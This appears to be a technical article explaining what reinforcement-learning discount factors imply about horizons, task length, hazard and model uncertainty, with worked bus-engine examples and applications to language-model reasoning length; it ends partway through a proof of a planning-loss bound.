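# What a Chosen Discount Factor Reveals About a Designer's Assumptions

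## Discount factors and the horizons they imply

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, using numerical rewards as feedback. Most such programs have a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a delayed reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts for 81 percent. The designer may choose a particular value because the task really is short, because data is scarce, because the learning algorithm handles long delays poorly, or simply because everyone else uses it.

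### A task small enough to solve by hand

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance manager who decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine. The engine has either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine has high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns only 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and guarantees low mileage in the next period.

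The agent is the manager, or a program in the manager's place. The state is the engine's condition, the actions are "keep" and "replace", and the rewards are the sums earned or paid. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "keep at low mileage, replace at high mileage". An episode is one complete run of the task, such as from the purchase of the bus to its sale. Some tasks consist of a single run with no natural end.

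The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment t onward, each with its discount:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Suppose the engine runs well for two periods, wears out, goes to the scrapyard in the third period, and its successor runs well in the fourth. The rewards are 1, 1, −0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9 they contribute 1 + 0.9 − 0.405 + 0.729 = 2.224 to the return, compared with 2.5 without discounting.

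Since wear is partly luck, the same policy can produce many different returns. The value function averages over them: it gives, for each state, the expected return under a given policy. For the policy "keep at low, replace at high" it follows from two equations:

V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [½V(low) + ½V(high)]

V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 × V(low)

The solution is V(low) = 5.3448 and V(high) = 4.3103, and no other policy does better at this discount factor. Keeping a worn engine for one more period before replacing it would lower the value by about 0.23. When γ is below roughly 0.61, the benefit of a new engine comes too late to offset the 0.5, and the best policy is to run the worn engine forever.

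One reason to discount is mathematical. If rewards have an upper limit and γ is below 1, even an endless sum of discounted rewards stays finite. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, discounting also makes the standard method of computing values converge, because each pass through equations like the two above multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Discounting isn't needed for these purposes when an episode is sure to end. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) describes the traditional division as a fixed γ below 1 for continuing tasks and γ = 1 for episodic ones. A designer with an endless task may therefore choose a γ below 1 just to make the problem well-defined.

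### From a number to a length

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. After discounting, an endless stream of equal rewards is worth as much as 1/(1−γ) of those rewards at full weight. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note that tree-search planners, which explore possible futures branch by branch, usually set their search depth to 1/(1−γ). The same figure is the average length of a task that has a 1−γ chance of stopping at every step, which is why *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) can treat discounting as a response to hazard.

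Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count toward the return. When γ is close to 1, a reward at the horizon has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate reward, and about 37 percent of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so describing an agent with γ = 0.99 as looking 100 steps ahead is only loosely accurate.

The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γᵏ = ½ for k gives ln(0.5)/ln(γ), which is about 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is near 1. The same formula applies when discounting the past, and *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses it to decide how long a system should remember past allocations.

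A stricter measure is the ε-horizon, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines as the smallest number of steps that holds all but a share ε of the total weight. After k steps the remaining share is γᵏ, so the ε-horizon is ln(ε)/ln(γ), rounded up to a whole step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is divided by the total weight, ignoring everything past the ε-horizon changes a policy's value by at most ε, a guarantee the other two measures lack.

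| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | ε-horizon, ε = 5% (steps) | ε-horizon, ε = 1% (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 998 | 1,533 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percent, multiplies every length in the table by about ten because it shrinks 1−γ tenfold. Discount factors are therefore better compared by 1−γ. The horizon for γ = 0.99 ranges from 69 to 459 steps depending on the measure, so a quoted horizon is of little use without its definition.

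A designer who picks γ also picks an effective horizon, whether or not they think of it that way. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* argues that discounting only appears to avoid this choice, because the weights impose an effective horizon even though the sum runs forever. It adds that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### Steps are not seconds

All these lengths are in steps. A time step is the real time between two decisions of the system, and γ does not specify how long it is. Lee (2026) writes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the discount is "part of the objective, not the physical sample interval".

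A robot that makes ten decisions per second at γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to fifty decisions per second and leaves γ alone, the same 100 steps last two seconds, even though how much the engineer values the future has not changed. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) show in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that, with γ fixed, the horizon in physical time shrinks towards zero along with the time step.

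The remedy is to choose a length in seconds first and work out γ from it:

γ = exp(−Δt/τ)

A discount factor γ applied at each time step of length Δt implies a time constant τ = −Δt/ln(γ), the delay at which a reward's weight falls to about 37 percent. For τ = 10 seconds, a time step of 0.1 seconds gives γ = 0.990, and one of 0.02 seconds gives γ = 0.998.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation, derives the exponential form from the single requirement that an extra delay should always reduce a reward's weight by the same fraction, however much time has already passed. If D(t) is the weight after a delay t, this means D(t+s) = D(t)·D(s). The only continuous functions between 0 and 1 that satisfy this equation have the form exp(−λt), and τ is 1/λ.

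When the time step is much shorter than τ, the formula is approximately γ = 1 − Δt/τ. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) uses this approximation. It fixes a physical time window for rewards and sets γ so that the effective horizon always spans that window, however often the controller acts.

A discount factor can mislead readers who overlook its time unit. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments at γ = 0.25 per second, which is about 0.95 per step at one decision every 40 milliseconds. Read as a per-step discount, 0.25 would suggest extreme impatience.

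OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2, illustrates the conversion. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the system observed every fourth frame, so a step lasted about 0.133 seconds. OpenAI (2018) raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997 and gave the corresponding half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes, which agrees with the formulas above. A later paper on the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives γ = 0.9993 as a horizon of 180 seconds. That figure is an effective horizon, while the five minutes is a half-life, so the two can't be compared directly. The half-lives for γ = 0.9993 and γ = 0.9997 are about 130 and 310 seconds, a ratio of more than two, whereas dividing five minutes by 180 seconds gives only about 1.7.

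### Training at one discount, scoring at another

So far, γ has only defined what counts as a good policy, but in practice there are often two discounts. People judge the finished policy by the evaluation discount, γ_eval. The planning or learning algorithm uses the guidance discount internally, and this may be lower. Jiang and colleagues, who draw this distinction, measure the effect of a mismatch by the planning loss, which is the value lost, under the evaluation discount, by following the computed policy instead of the best one. They also show that a lower guidance discount can reduce this loss when the agent's model of its task comes from limited data. Lee's remark that the discount is part of the objective therefore applies to the evaluation discount, but not necessarily to a guidance discount.

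According to Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, practitioners usually train with a discount below 1 and then report the undiscounted total reward. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the time limit in their robot simulations, a reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.00004 in the discounted return from the first step, but a weight of 1 in the reported score. An observer who took 0.99 as the designer's view of late rewards would underestimate the weight of that last reward by a factor of more than 20,000.

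A designer can have a practical reason to choose a lower discount than the objective implies. Zhang and colleagues trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, at five discounts from 0.95 to 1 and scored every policy on undiscounted reward. The best discount was always below 1, even though a discount of 1 matched the score.

Actor-critic algorithms have two parts, a critic that estimates the value function and an actor that chooses the actions. In theory, the updates of both should use the same discount. Most implementations apply it to the critic but omit it from the weighting of the actor's updates, which makes a single "0.99" in a configuration file harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe what the resulting procedure optimises as an open problem.

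*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The experimenters used binary search to find the lowest γ that did not reduce undiscounted accuracy. A γ chosen this way reflects a preference for brevity and a limit on how much accuracy to give up for it, rather than a forecast.

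Economists use the term "discount factor" differently, to mean a person's own willingness to trade present for future consumption. Rawat explains that they treat this willingness as a basic fact about preferences. In reinforcement learning, the number is often a tuning parameter, and an engineer may change it after a bad training run without changing what they want the system to do.

### Three readers of the same number

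Credit assignment is the work of finding out which earlier actions caused a later reward. It is easy with the bus engine, because the benefits of a replacement appear within a period or two. It is harder in Dota 2, where a plan can take thousands of steps to produce a reward, with thousands of other actions in between. A longer horizon brings more distant consequences into the return, but, as *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* points out, it also increases the number of actions that could have caused a reward, which makes learning harder. A modest γ may therefore reflect only the designer's doubts about the algorithm, rather than any view about the task.

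How much of this an observer can untangle depends on what information they have. The training configuration gives the exact discount factor and may also include the time step and the termination rule, which is the condition that ends an episode. It may well not include the evaluation discount, which often shows only in how the designers report their results.

Someone who sees only behaviour can infer much less about γ. An observer who watches the bus manager replace every worn engine, and who knows all the costs and the odds of wear, can conclude only that γ is above about 0.61, assuming the manager's policy is the best one. The manager would act the same way whether γ were 0.7 or 0.999.

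The remaining reader is the trained system itself, if it can answer questions about its own training, as a language model can. The discount factor shaped the updates to its parameters, but the finished policy does not usually take γ as an input. Unless its training data or instructions include the configuration, the system has to infer γ from its own behaviour, much as an outsider would.

Each of these readers may want to infer from γ what the person who chose it believed about how long the task lasts, how good the data are, and how far the algorithm can be trusted. What must a reader know besides the number itself for that inference to be useful?

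## What a discount says about how long a task is expected to last

The expected length of the task is the easiest to calculate of the beliefs that might lie behind a discount factor. Discounting changes a reward's expected value exactly as a fixed chance of the task ending at each step would.

### A task that may stop at any step

Suppose the bus manager no longer discounts, but after every period there is a 10 percent chance that the company closes the route and the bus earns nothing more. The manager is sure to collect the first period's reward, and has a 90 percent chance of collecting the second and an 81 percent chance of collecting the third. These probabilities equal the weights on the same rewards in the discounted return at γ = 0.9. The values found earlier, 5.34 for a low-mileage engine and 4.31 for a high-mileage one, are therefore also the average total earnings without discounting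 when the route may close, and the best policy stays the same.

In general, let N be the number of steps before the task stops, and let the task continue after each step with probability γ. The chance that N exceeds k is then γᵏ, and so

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N] = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

These chances add up to the mean of N, which is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a task that lasts 100 steps on average. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* shows that, for every policy, state and action, the value is the same whether the agent discounts or faces the risk. We therefore can't tell from the values alone which of the two the designer had in mind.

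The equivalence holds only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. A walking robot that falls less often when it slows down doesn't meet this condition, because its risk of falling depends on its policy. Stopping must also add no penalty, such as a repair bill.

Even then, only the averages are equal. If every step pays 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is always 100. The undiscounted total up to a random stop also averages 100, but half the runs end within 69 steps and about 5 percent last more than 300. A designer who worries about bad runs can't treat the two as the same. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) combined three attitudes to risk with two ways of discounting in a small grid with six possible destinations, and each combination had a different best destination.

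If a task has a constant 1% chance of stopping at each step, then even after 1,000 steps it should run for another 100 on average. This assumption fits equipment that fails at random, but not a football match, which has a scheduled length.

In continuous time, the chance of stopping becomes a hazard rate λ, the inverse of the time constant τ, so a time constant of ten seconds corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.1 per second. The hazard may be that the reward is lost rather than that the task ends. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a borrower who may default and an animal whose food store others may raid. A lender should charge interest in line with the chance of default per unit of time.

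### When the hazard rate is itself uncertain

Read as a belief about hazard, a single γ leaves no room for doubt: the designer knows the rate and knows that it never changes. A designer who is unsure would assign a probability density p(λ) to the possible rates and average the survival chances over them. The weight of a reward after a delay t is then

d(t) = ∫₀^∞ p(λ) exp(−λt) dλ

This result comes from the evolutionary theorist Sozou, whose 1998 work *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* builds on. If p(λ) puts all its weight on one rate, d(t) is the usual exponential discount. If p(λ) is an exponential density with mean k, the integral works out as

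d(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

which is hyperbolic discounting. Psychologists have long used this curve to describe how people, pigeons and rats value delayed rewards. The table compares three beliefs with the same average hazard rate, 0.01 per step.

| Belief about the hazard rate | Discount function | Weight after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
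| Exactly 0.01 | exp(−0.01t) | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.007 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.02, all equally likely | (1 − exp(−0.02t))/(0.02t) | 0.906 | 0.432 | 0.100 |
| Exponential density with mean 0.01 | 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

The three beliefs are almost indistinguishable at short delays, but at 500 steps the last gives a reward about 25 times as much weight as the first. Uncertainty about the hazard rate gives distant rewards more weight because a task that is still running after 500 steps probably has a low hazard rate, so the risk of one more step is smaller than it seemed at the start. Under the exponential belief, the estimated rate falls from k to k/(1 + kt). In an example from Moghimi and colleagues with k = 1, waiting from step 0 to step 1 halves a reward's weight, but waiting from step 9 to step 10 reduces it by only one eleventh.

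Preferences can reverse as a result. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* describes a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Any hyperbolic discount with k above 0.1 per day produces both choices, but no exponential discount does.

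Under either of the uncertain beliefs in the table, the task's expected length is infinite, because very low hazard rates are possible and they allow very long tasks. The median is still finite, at 100 steps for the hyperbolic curve and 69 for the exponential one. A reader who wants to turn a discount function into an expected length should therefore first check that the mean is finite.

#### From the discount function back to the belief

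The integral above is the Laplace transform of p(λ), and no two beliefs have the same transform, so someone who knew d(t) at every delay, and knew that hazard was the only reason for discounting, could recover the designer's whole belief. For instance, the slope of d(t) at zero delay gives the average hazard rate. In practice, tiny errors in d(t) can lead to very different recovered beliefs, as the column for 10 steps suggests.

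The condition about hazard is harder to satisfy than the one about knowing d(t). *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou assumes that a delayed reward is worth its expected value and no less, which rules out plain dislike of waiting. Moghimi and colleagues list several purposes that discounting serves in reinforcement learning. It can express a preference about time, stand in for an unknown end, or reduce errors and variance in learning. If impatience lowers a reward's weight at a rate ρ and hazard lowers it at a rate λ, the designer's discount is

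γ = exp(−(λ + ρ)Δt)

where Δt is the time step, and γ reveals only the sum. A discount of 0.99 could come from a task that lasts 100 steps on average and a designer with no impatience, or from a task that lasts 200 steps and a designer whose impatience accounts for the other half of the discount.

The discount factor can still give a minimum for the task's expected length. If the designer's other reasons for discounting only lower the weight of later rewards, and γ is the only place where the designer has allowed for the task's end, then the expected length is at least 1/(1−γ), but it could be longer.

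A hyperbolic curve doesn't prove that the hazard rate is uncertain, either. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* notes that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can produce the same kind of curve and the same preference reversals.

#### One number for an uncertain hazard

Most designers use a single γ even when they are unsure of the hazard. Pathworld, a test environment from the same paper, shows how this affects the inference. The agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths have larger rewards but leave more time for something to go wrong. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a hazard rate, hidden from the agent, from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05.

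An agent with the matching hyperbolic discount estimated the value of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount. An agent with a γ of 0.975 did choose the best path, but that γ corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.025, half the true average. The γ that corresponds to the true average is about 0.951, and by the formulas above, an agent using it would choose path 3, although paths 4 and 5 are worth more. So even when the discount stands only for risk, a designer who tunes γ for good decisions can end up with a value that is wrong about the average risk by a factor of two.

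In the hyperbolic version, it also matters whether the agent keeps track of elapsed time. After t steps without a stop, the designer's belief should have shifted towards low hazard rates. A policy that depends only on the current state can't reflect this shift, so it applies the steep early part of the curve again at every step. Moghimi and colleagues fault *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* for using such policies. Their method lets the policy depend on time, and it achieved higher returns, including on Atari video games. The objection doesn't matter in Pathworld, because the agent makes only one choice, at the start.

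A designer may also choose a hyperbolic discount for reasons unrelated to hazard. An agent with hyperbolic discounting beat a strong baseline on 14 of 19 sampled Atari games. But a second agent learned the same set of value functions while acting on an ordinary exponential discount, and it did about as well. The gain seems to have come from learning over many horizons at once, and a designer could adopt the method for that reason alone.

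### Deadlines and endings that the environment already contains

Many tasks have a known length, which a discount factor describes poorly. In a task of exactly 200 steps where every reward counts equally, the correct weights are 1 up to step 200 and 0 afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the reward on the last step has only 13.5 percent of the weight of the reward on the first. Setting γ = 0.995 matches the average length, but the last reward still loses more than 60 percent of its weight, and about 37 percent of the total weight falls on steps after the task ends. No other value reproduces the deadline, because γᵏ falls by the same proportion at every step. Mixing many hazard rates doesn't help, because every such mixture also declines smoothly from the start.

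Behaviour near the deadline also differs. If the bus manager knows that the route closes after ten periods, replacing a worn engine in the tenth is a mistake, since replacement costs 0.5 and keeping the engine earns 0.2. With two periods left, replacement is better because it earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 for running the worn engine twice. The best policy thus depends on the time remaining. A policy computed from γ alone is the same in every period, so the manager either replaces worn engines right up to the end or never replaces one.

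Someone who wants to interpret γ also has to know whether the training environment ends episodes by itself. Suppose that a simulator stops with a 1 percent chance at every step, and that the designer sets γ = 0.99 to represent the same risk. The risk now counts twice. A reward k steps ahead has an expected weight of 0.99ᵏ × 0.99ᵏ, or about 0.98ᵏ, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. If the simulator has a chance q of stopping, the horizon is

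1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

Whether this is an error depends on what γ is for. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* presents discounting as a way to prepare a policy for dangers absent from its training. If the real system can fail in ways the simulator leaves out, it is reasonable to use a discount as well as simulated endings. In the paper's Pathworld experiments, the agent trains with a discount and no hazard, then faces a hazard in testing, where rewards are not discounted.

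Some researchers prefer not to discount at all when a task has a natural end. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, note that robot planners usually minimise a real quantity, such as the time or energy a robot uses to reach its goal. They regard the discount factor as an arbitrary parameter with little engineering meaning. They also analyse when discounting makes a robot fail to reach the goal.

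Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stands still and a penalty of 12 for taking the only route to its goal. At γ = 0.9, standing still forever has a discounted penalty of 10, so the robot never sets off. That is the right decision if the mission has a 10 percent chance of cancellation at every step. But if nobody will cancel the mission, the total penalty for waiting grows without limit, and the robot should go.

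### Rules that compute γ from episode length

A few designers publish the formula that connects their discount to the length of the task. *TD-MPC2* (2023), which describes an algorithm that learns a model of a simulated robot and plans with it, has the rule

γ = 1 − 5/T, kept between 0.95 and 0.995

where T is the expected number of decisions in an episode. An episode in the DMControl collection of tasks lasts 1,000 simulator steps. As the algorithm holds each action for two steps, T is 500 and γ is 0.99. In the other three collections T is 100, which gives γ = 0.95.

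Between the limits, solving for T gives T = 5/(1−γ), so the effective horizon is only a fifth of the episode. Applying the stopping equivalence to γ = 0.99 would suggest an average length of 100 decisions, when the designers had 500 in mind. At the limits, γ gives only a range for T, with 0.95 meaning 100 decisions or fewer and 0.995 meaning 1,000 or more.

The tasks have no conditions that end them early, and *TD-MPC2* treats them as endless tasks that the experimenters cut off after a fixed time, so T is not a forecast in the sense of the stopping equivalence either. The paper does not derive the factor of five. It notes that the rule gives 0.99 for DMControl, the value most widely used there, so the designers may have picked the factor partly to agree with existing practice.

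For tasks of variable or unknown length, *TD-MPC2* suggests using an average length, an informed guess, or simply γ = 0.99. A discount of 0.99 can therefore mean either that an episode has 500 decisions or that the designer doesn't know how many it has. The experimenters also used the same discounts for two rival algorithms to keep the comparison fair, so γ in those runs isn't evidence of what the rivals' own designers believed.

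Should a longer task have a higher discount factor? In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) tried ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, on three grid-world tasks, with episodes capped at several thousand steps.

| Task | Maximum steps | Best effective horizon (steps) | Horizon from the *TD-MPC2* rule (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting 40 scattered items | 5,000 | 16–32 | 200 |
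| Reaching a goal among lava cells | 2,500 | 32–512 | 200 |
| Collecting a large reward before it vanishes, then small ones | 6,250 | 128 | 200 |

The last column shows that the *TD-MPC2* rule, applied to the maximum length, gives its upper limit of 0.995 in all three cases. That value is within the best range for the second task but far too high for the first. The comparison is a little unfair because an agent that collects everything quickly finishes well before the maximum. But the experiments also varied the first task without changing its maximum length, and the best horizon was about 16 steps when the items were close together and about 32 when they were widely scattered. The best γ was also higher when there were fewer items. The distance to the next reward seems to have mattered more than the length of the episode.

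A single γ causes a different problem when episodes vary greatly in length. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and selects candidate solutions, while it ran. Some searches take far longer than others, and a conventional discount consistently made the agents perform worse. Setting γ = 1 solved the problem for DDQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, but not for PPO, whose learning signal became too noisy. Both algorithms were trained on the same tasks, so if they end up with different discounts, the difference reflects the algorithms rather than how long a search lasts.

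### Discounting to make a language model reason more briefly

When a language model learns by reinforcement, each step is usually one token (a word or part of a word), and the reward comes at the end of the response. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for such models set γ = 1, which makes a correct answer worth the same however long it takes. The stopping interpretation doesn't fit here, because it would imply that the response never ends, whereas every response ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

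The experiments on shorter reasoning in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* used a lower γ and gave each response the reward

R = γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The final answer and the formatting are exempt. When the experimenters discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by half a point to a point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

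For γ close to 1, the expected discounted reward for correctness is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L the average number of steps that a successful response takes. As γ approaches 1, the second term shrinks and accuracy decides which policy is best. Length matters only between policies that are equally accurate. The paper proves that, for a finite set of possible policies, there is always some threshold below 1 above which the best policies are the most accurate ones and, among those, the shortest. If γ is below the threshold, the model may do better by giving up some accuracy for speed.

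In this setting, 1−γ is the share of a correct answer's value that the designer will give up to save one token. Suppose a model can reason for 400 tokens and be right 92 percent of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 90 percent of the time. The shorter method has the higher discounted value once γ drops below about 0.99989. The effective horizon at that γ is about 9,100 tokens, more than twenty times the length of either response, so it makes no sense as a forecast of response length. The γ does make sense as a trade-off between accuracy and length, because a discount of 0.00011 per token over the extra 200 tokens comes to about 2.2 percent, which equals the longer method's relative gain in accuracy.

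The experimenters' search for the lowest harmless γ gave these results for two open models on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
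| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

The γ that such a search finds depends on both the model and the problems, so we can't assume the same value means the same thing for another model.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, are more wary of discounting. They prefer it to a fixed penalty per token, which can teach a model to stop early without solving the problem. But they warn that a discount shortens the model's decision horizon. If a problem needs more reasoning than the horizon covers, the reward for a correct answer becomes too small to learn from.

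The results in the table don't settle this, because the responses are short. Even counting the larger models in the same experiments, the longest average was 1,264 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues report an average of about 7,500 tokens for one small reasoning model's correct answers on a hard mathematics competition. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer keeps 28 percent of its value after 1,264 tokens and 0.06 percent after 7,500. A designer who trains a model on problems that need long answers would need a γ much closer to 1.

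Fatemi and colleagues recommend a different setting, PPO's λ (unrelated to the hazard rate), which controls how far a surprise late in a response affects the credit of earlier tokens. They show that with γ = 1 and λ below 1, training favours short responses when rewards are positive and long ones when rewards are negative. A second round of training on problems that the model can sometimes solve cut response length by 54 percent in one model and 40 percent in another, without loss of accuracy. Designers who follow this advice want short responses, but their choice of γ doesn't reflect that preference.

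A low discount factor can change how a model reasons, as well as for how long. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which the correctness reward and the repetition penalty had separate discount factors. A low factor worked well for the penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the repeated tokens. A higher factor worked better for correctness. When it was lowered, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that didn't lead straight to an answer. Both factors applied to the same responses, so they can't both have been forecasts of response length.

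Sometimes a discount factor applies to something other than time. *Know When to Stop* (2026) deals with models that reach a correct answer, confirm it several times and then drift away from it. Reaching the answer earns full credit, the first confirmation earns γ, the second γ², and so on down to a minimum. The exponent counts confirmations, regardless of how many tokens each takes, so 1/(1−γ) is not a length in steps.

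*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training one model with a range of discounts, each paired with an instruction. A steep discount would go with "Work as quickly as possible", and a mild one with "Take as much time as needed". The model would receive a description of its discount as part of the input, so the user, rather than the designer, would choose how much it hurries.

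## Lower discounts as a remedy for limited data and inaccurate models

A designer may expect a task to last a thousand steps and still make the program plan as if only the next ten mattered. One reason is that the designer distrusts the program's model, its estimate of how each action changes the state. A long plan relies on many predictions in a row, and their errors add up. A low discount factor then works as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps what the program learns simpler so that it fits noise less.

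### Planning from a handful of records

Suppose the bus manager knows what every action earns or costs but not how fast engines wear out. The manager has records of n past periods for each combination of engine condition and action, and plans as if the recorded frequencies were the true probabilities. Engineers call this approach certainty equivalence. If low-mileage engines wore out in four of five recorded periods, the manager assumes an 80 percent chance of wear, even if the true chance is 50 percent.

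Jiang and colleagues analyse the general case, in which the planner finds the best policy for the estimated model at the guidance discount γ. They measure the planning loss in the state where it is largest. With an exact model, planning at the evaluation discount γ_eval gives zero loss, so the only reason to use a lower discount would be to save computation. With an estimated model, the number of policies the planner can choose between gives another reason.

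### Fewer policies to choose from

If the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities can take any values, some policies are optimal for at least one set of probabilities and others are never optimal. Jiang and colleagues write Π_γ for the set of policies that can be optimal at discount factor γ. Ignoring ties, a planner that uses γ will return a policy from this set whatever the data.

The bus task has four policies, and at γ = 0 the set contains only the one that keeps every engine. Replacing a worn engine is most attractive if a new engine never wears out and a worn one stays worn. In that case, replacing it is worth −0.5 + γ/(1−γ) and keeping it is worth 0.2/(1−γ), so replacement is better only if γ is above about 0.467. Replacing a low-mileage engine is never optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. The set therefore contains one policy when γ is below about 0.467 and two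 when γ is above it.

A manager who plans at γ = 0.4 will run worn engines forever regardless of the records, so misleading records can't change the plan. But if the company judges results at γ_eval = 0.9, this policy has a planning loss of 2.31, more than half of the 4.31 that a worn engine is worth under the best policy.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the set behaves similarly in every finite task. At γ = 0 it contains exactly one policy if each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. It never loses a policy as γ rises. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies when γ is close enough to 1, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

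To see why no policy drops out, take one that is best at γ under some set of odds, and slow the task down so that with probability α nothing happens in a step. If a planner uses a higher discount γ′ in the slowed task, and

α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ)

then every policy's value is its old value multiplied by the same constant, and the best policy is still the best. For γ = 0.5 and γ′ = 0.9, α is 0.89 and the constant is 5.

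The lower limit on the size comes from a construction with two special states. One offers the highest reward of all, the other's best reward is lower, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. In every other state, the policy's action leads to the good state and any other action leads to the bad one. Once γ is high enough, an endless stream of the better reward outweighs any immediate difference, so the policy is optimal. This works for any choice of actions in the other |S| − 2 states.

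Jiang and colleagues call this "almost all" of the |A|^|S| possible policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, the theorem guarantees only a quarter of them (256 of 1,024), although the real number may be higher.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the set grows gradually or jumps at some value of γ. A jump would make γ a poor tool for fine adjustment. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) estimated the growth by drawing random transition probabilities for tasks with 10 states and 2 actions and counting the different best policies. The count rose smoothly, roughly as 11e^γ − 10, from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. The latter figure must be an undercount, since the theorem guarantees 256 policies for γ near 1. Random draws seldom produce the probabilities that make an unusual policy best. Still, the smooth rise suggests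 that γ can be used for fine adjustment.

### A bound on the planning loss

Jiang and colleagues combine the cost of a short horizon with the cost of a poor model in one inequality. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R_max × (γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ)/(2n)]

The first term bounds the loss from planning with a shorter horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ), because switching from one discount to the other can't change any policy's value by more than that. It falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval.

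The rest is the estimation cost, and its proof has three steps:

1. The planner chooses the policy that looks best in the estimated model. It may overrate this policy and underrate the one that is really best, so the loss is at most twice the largest error in the value of any policy in Π_γ.
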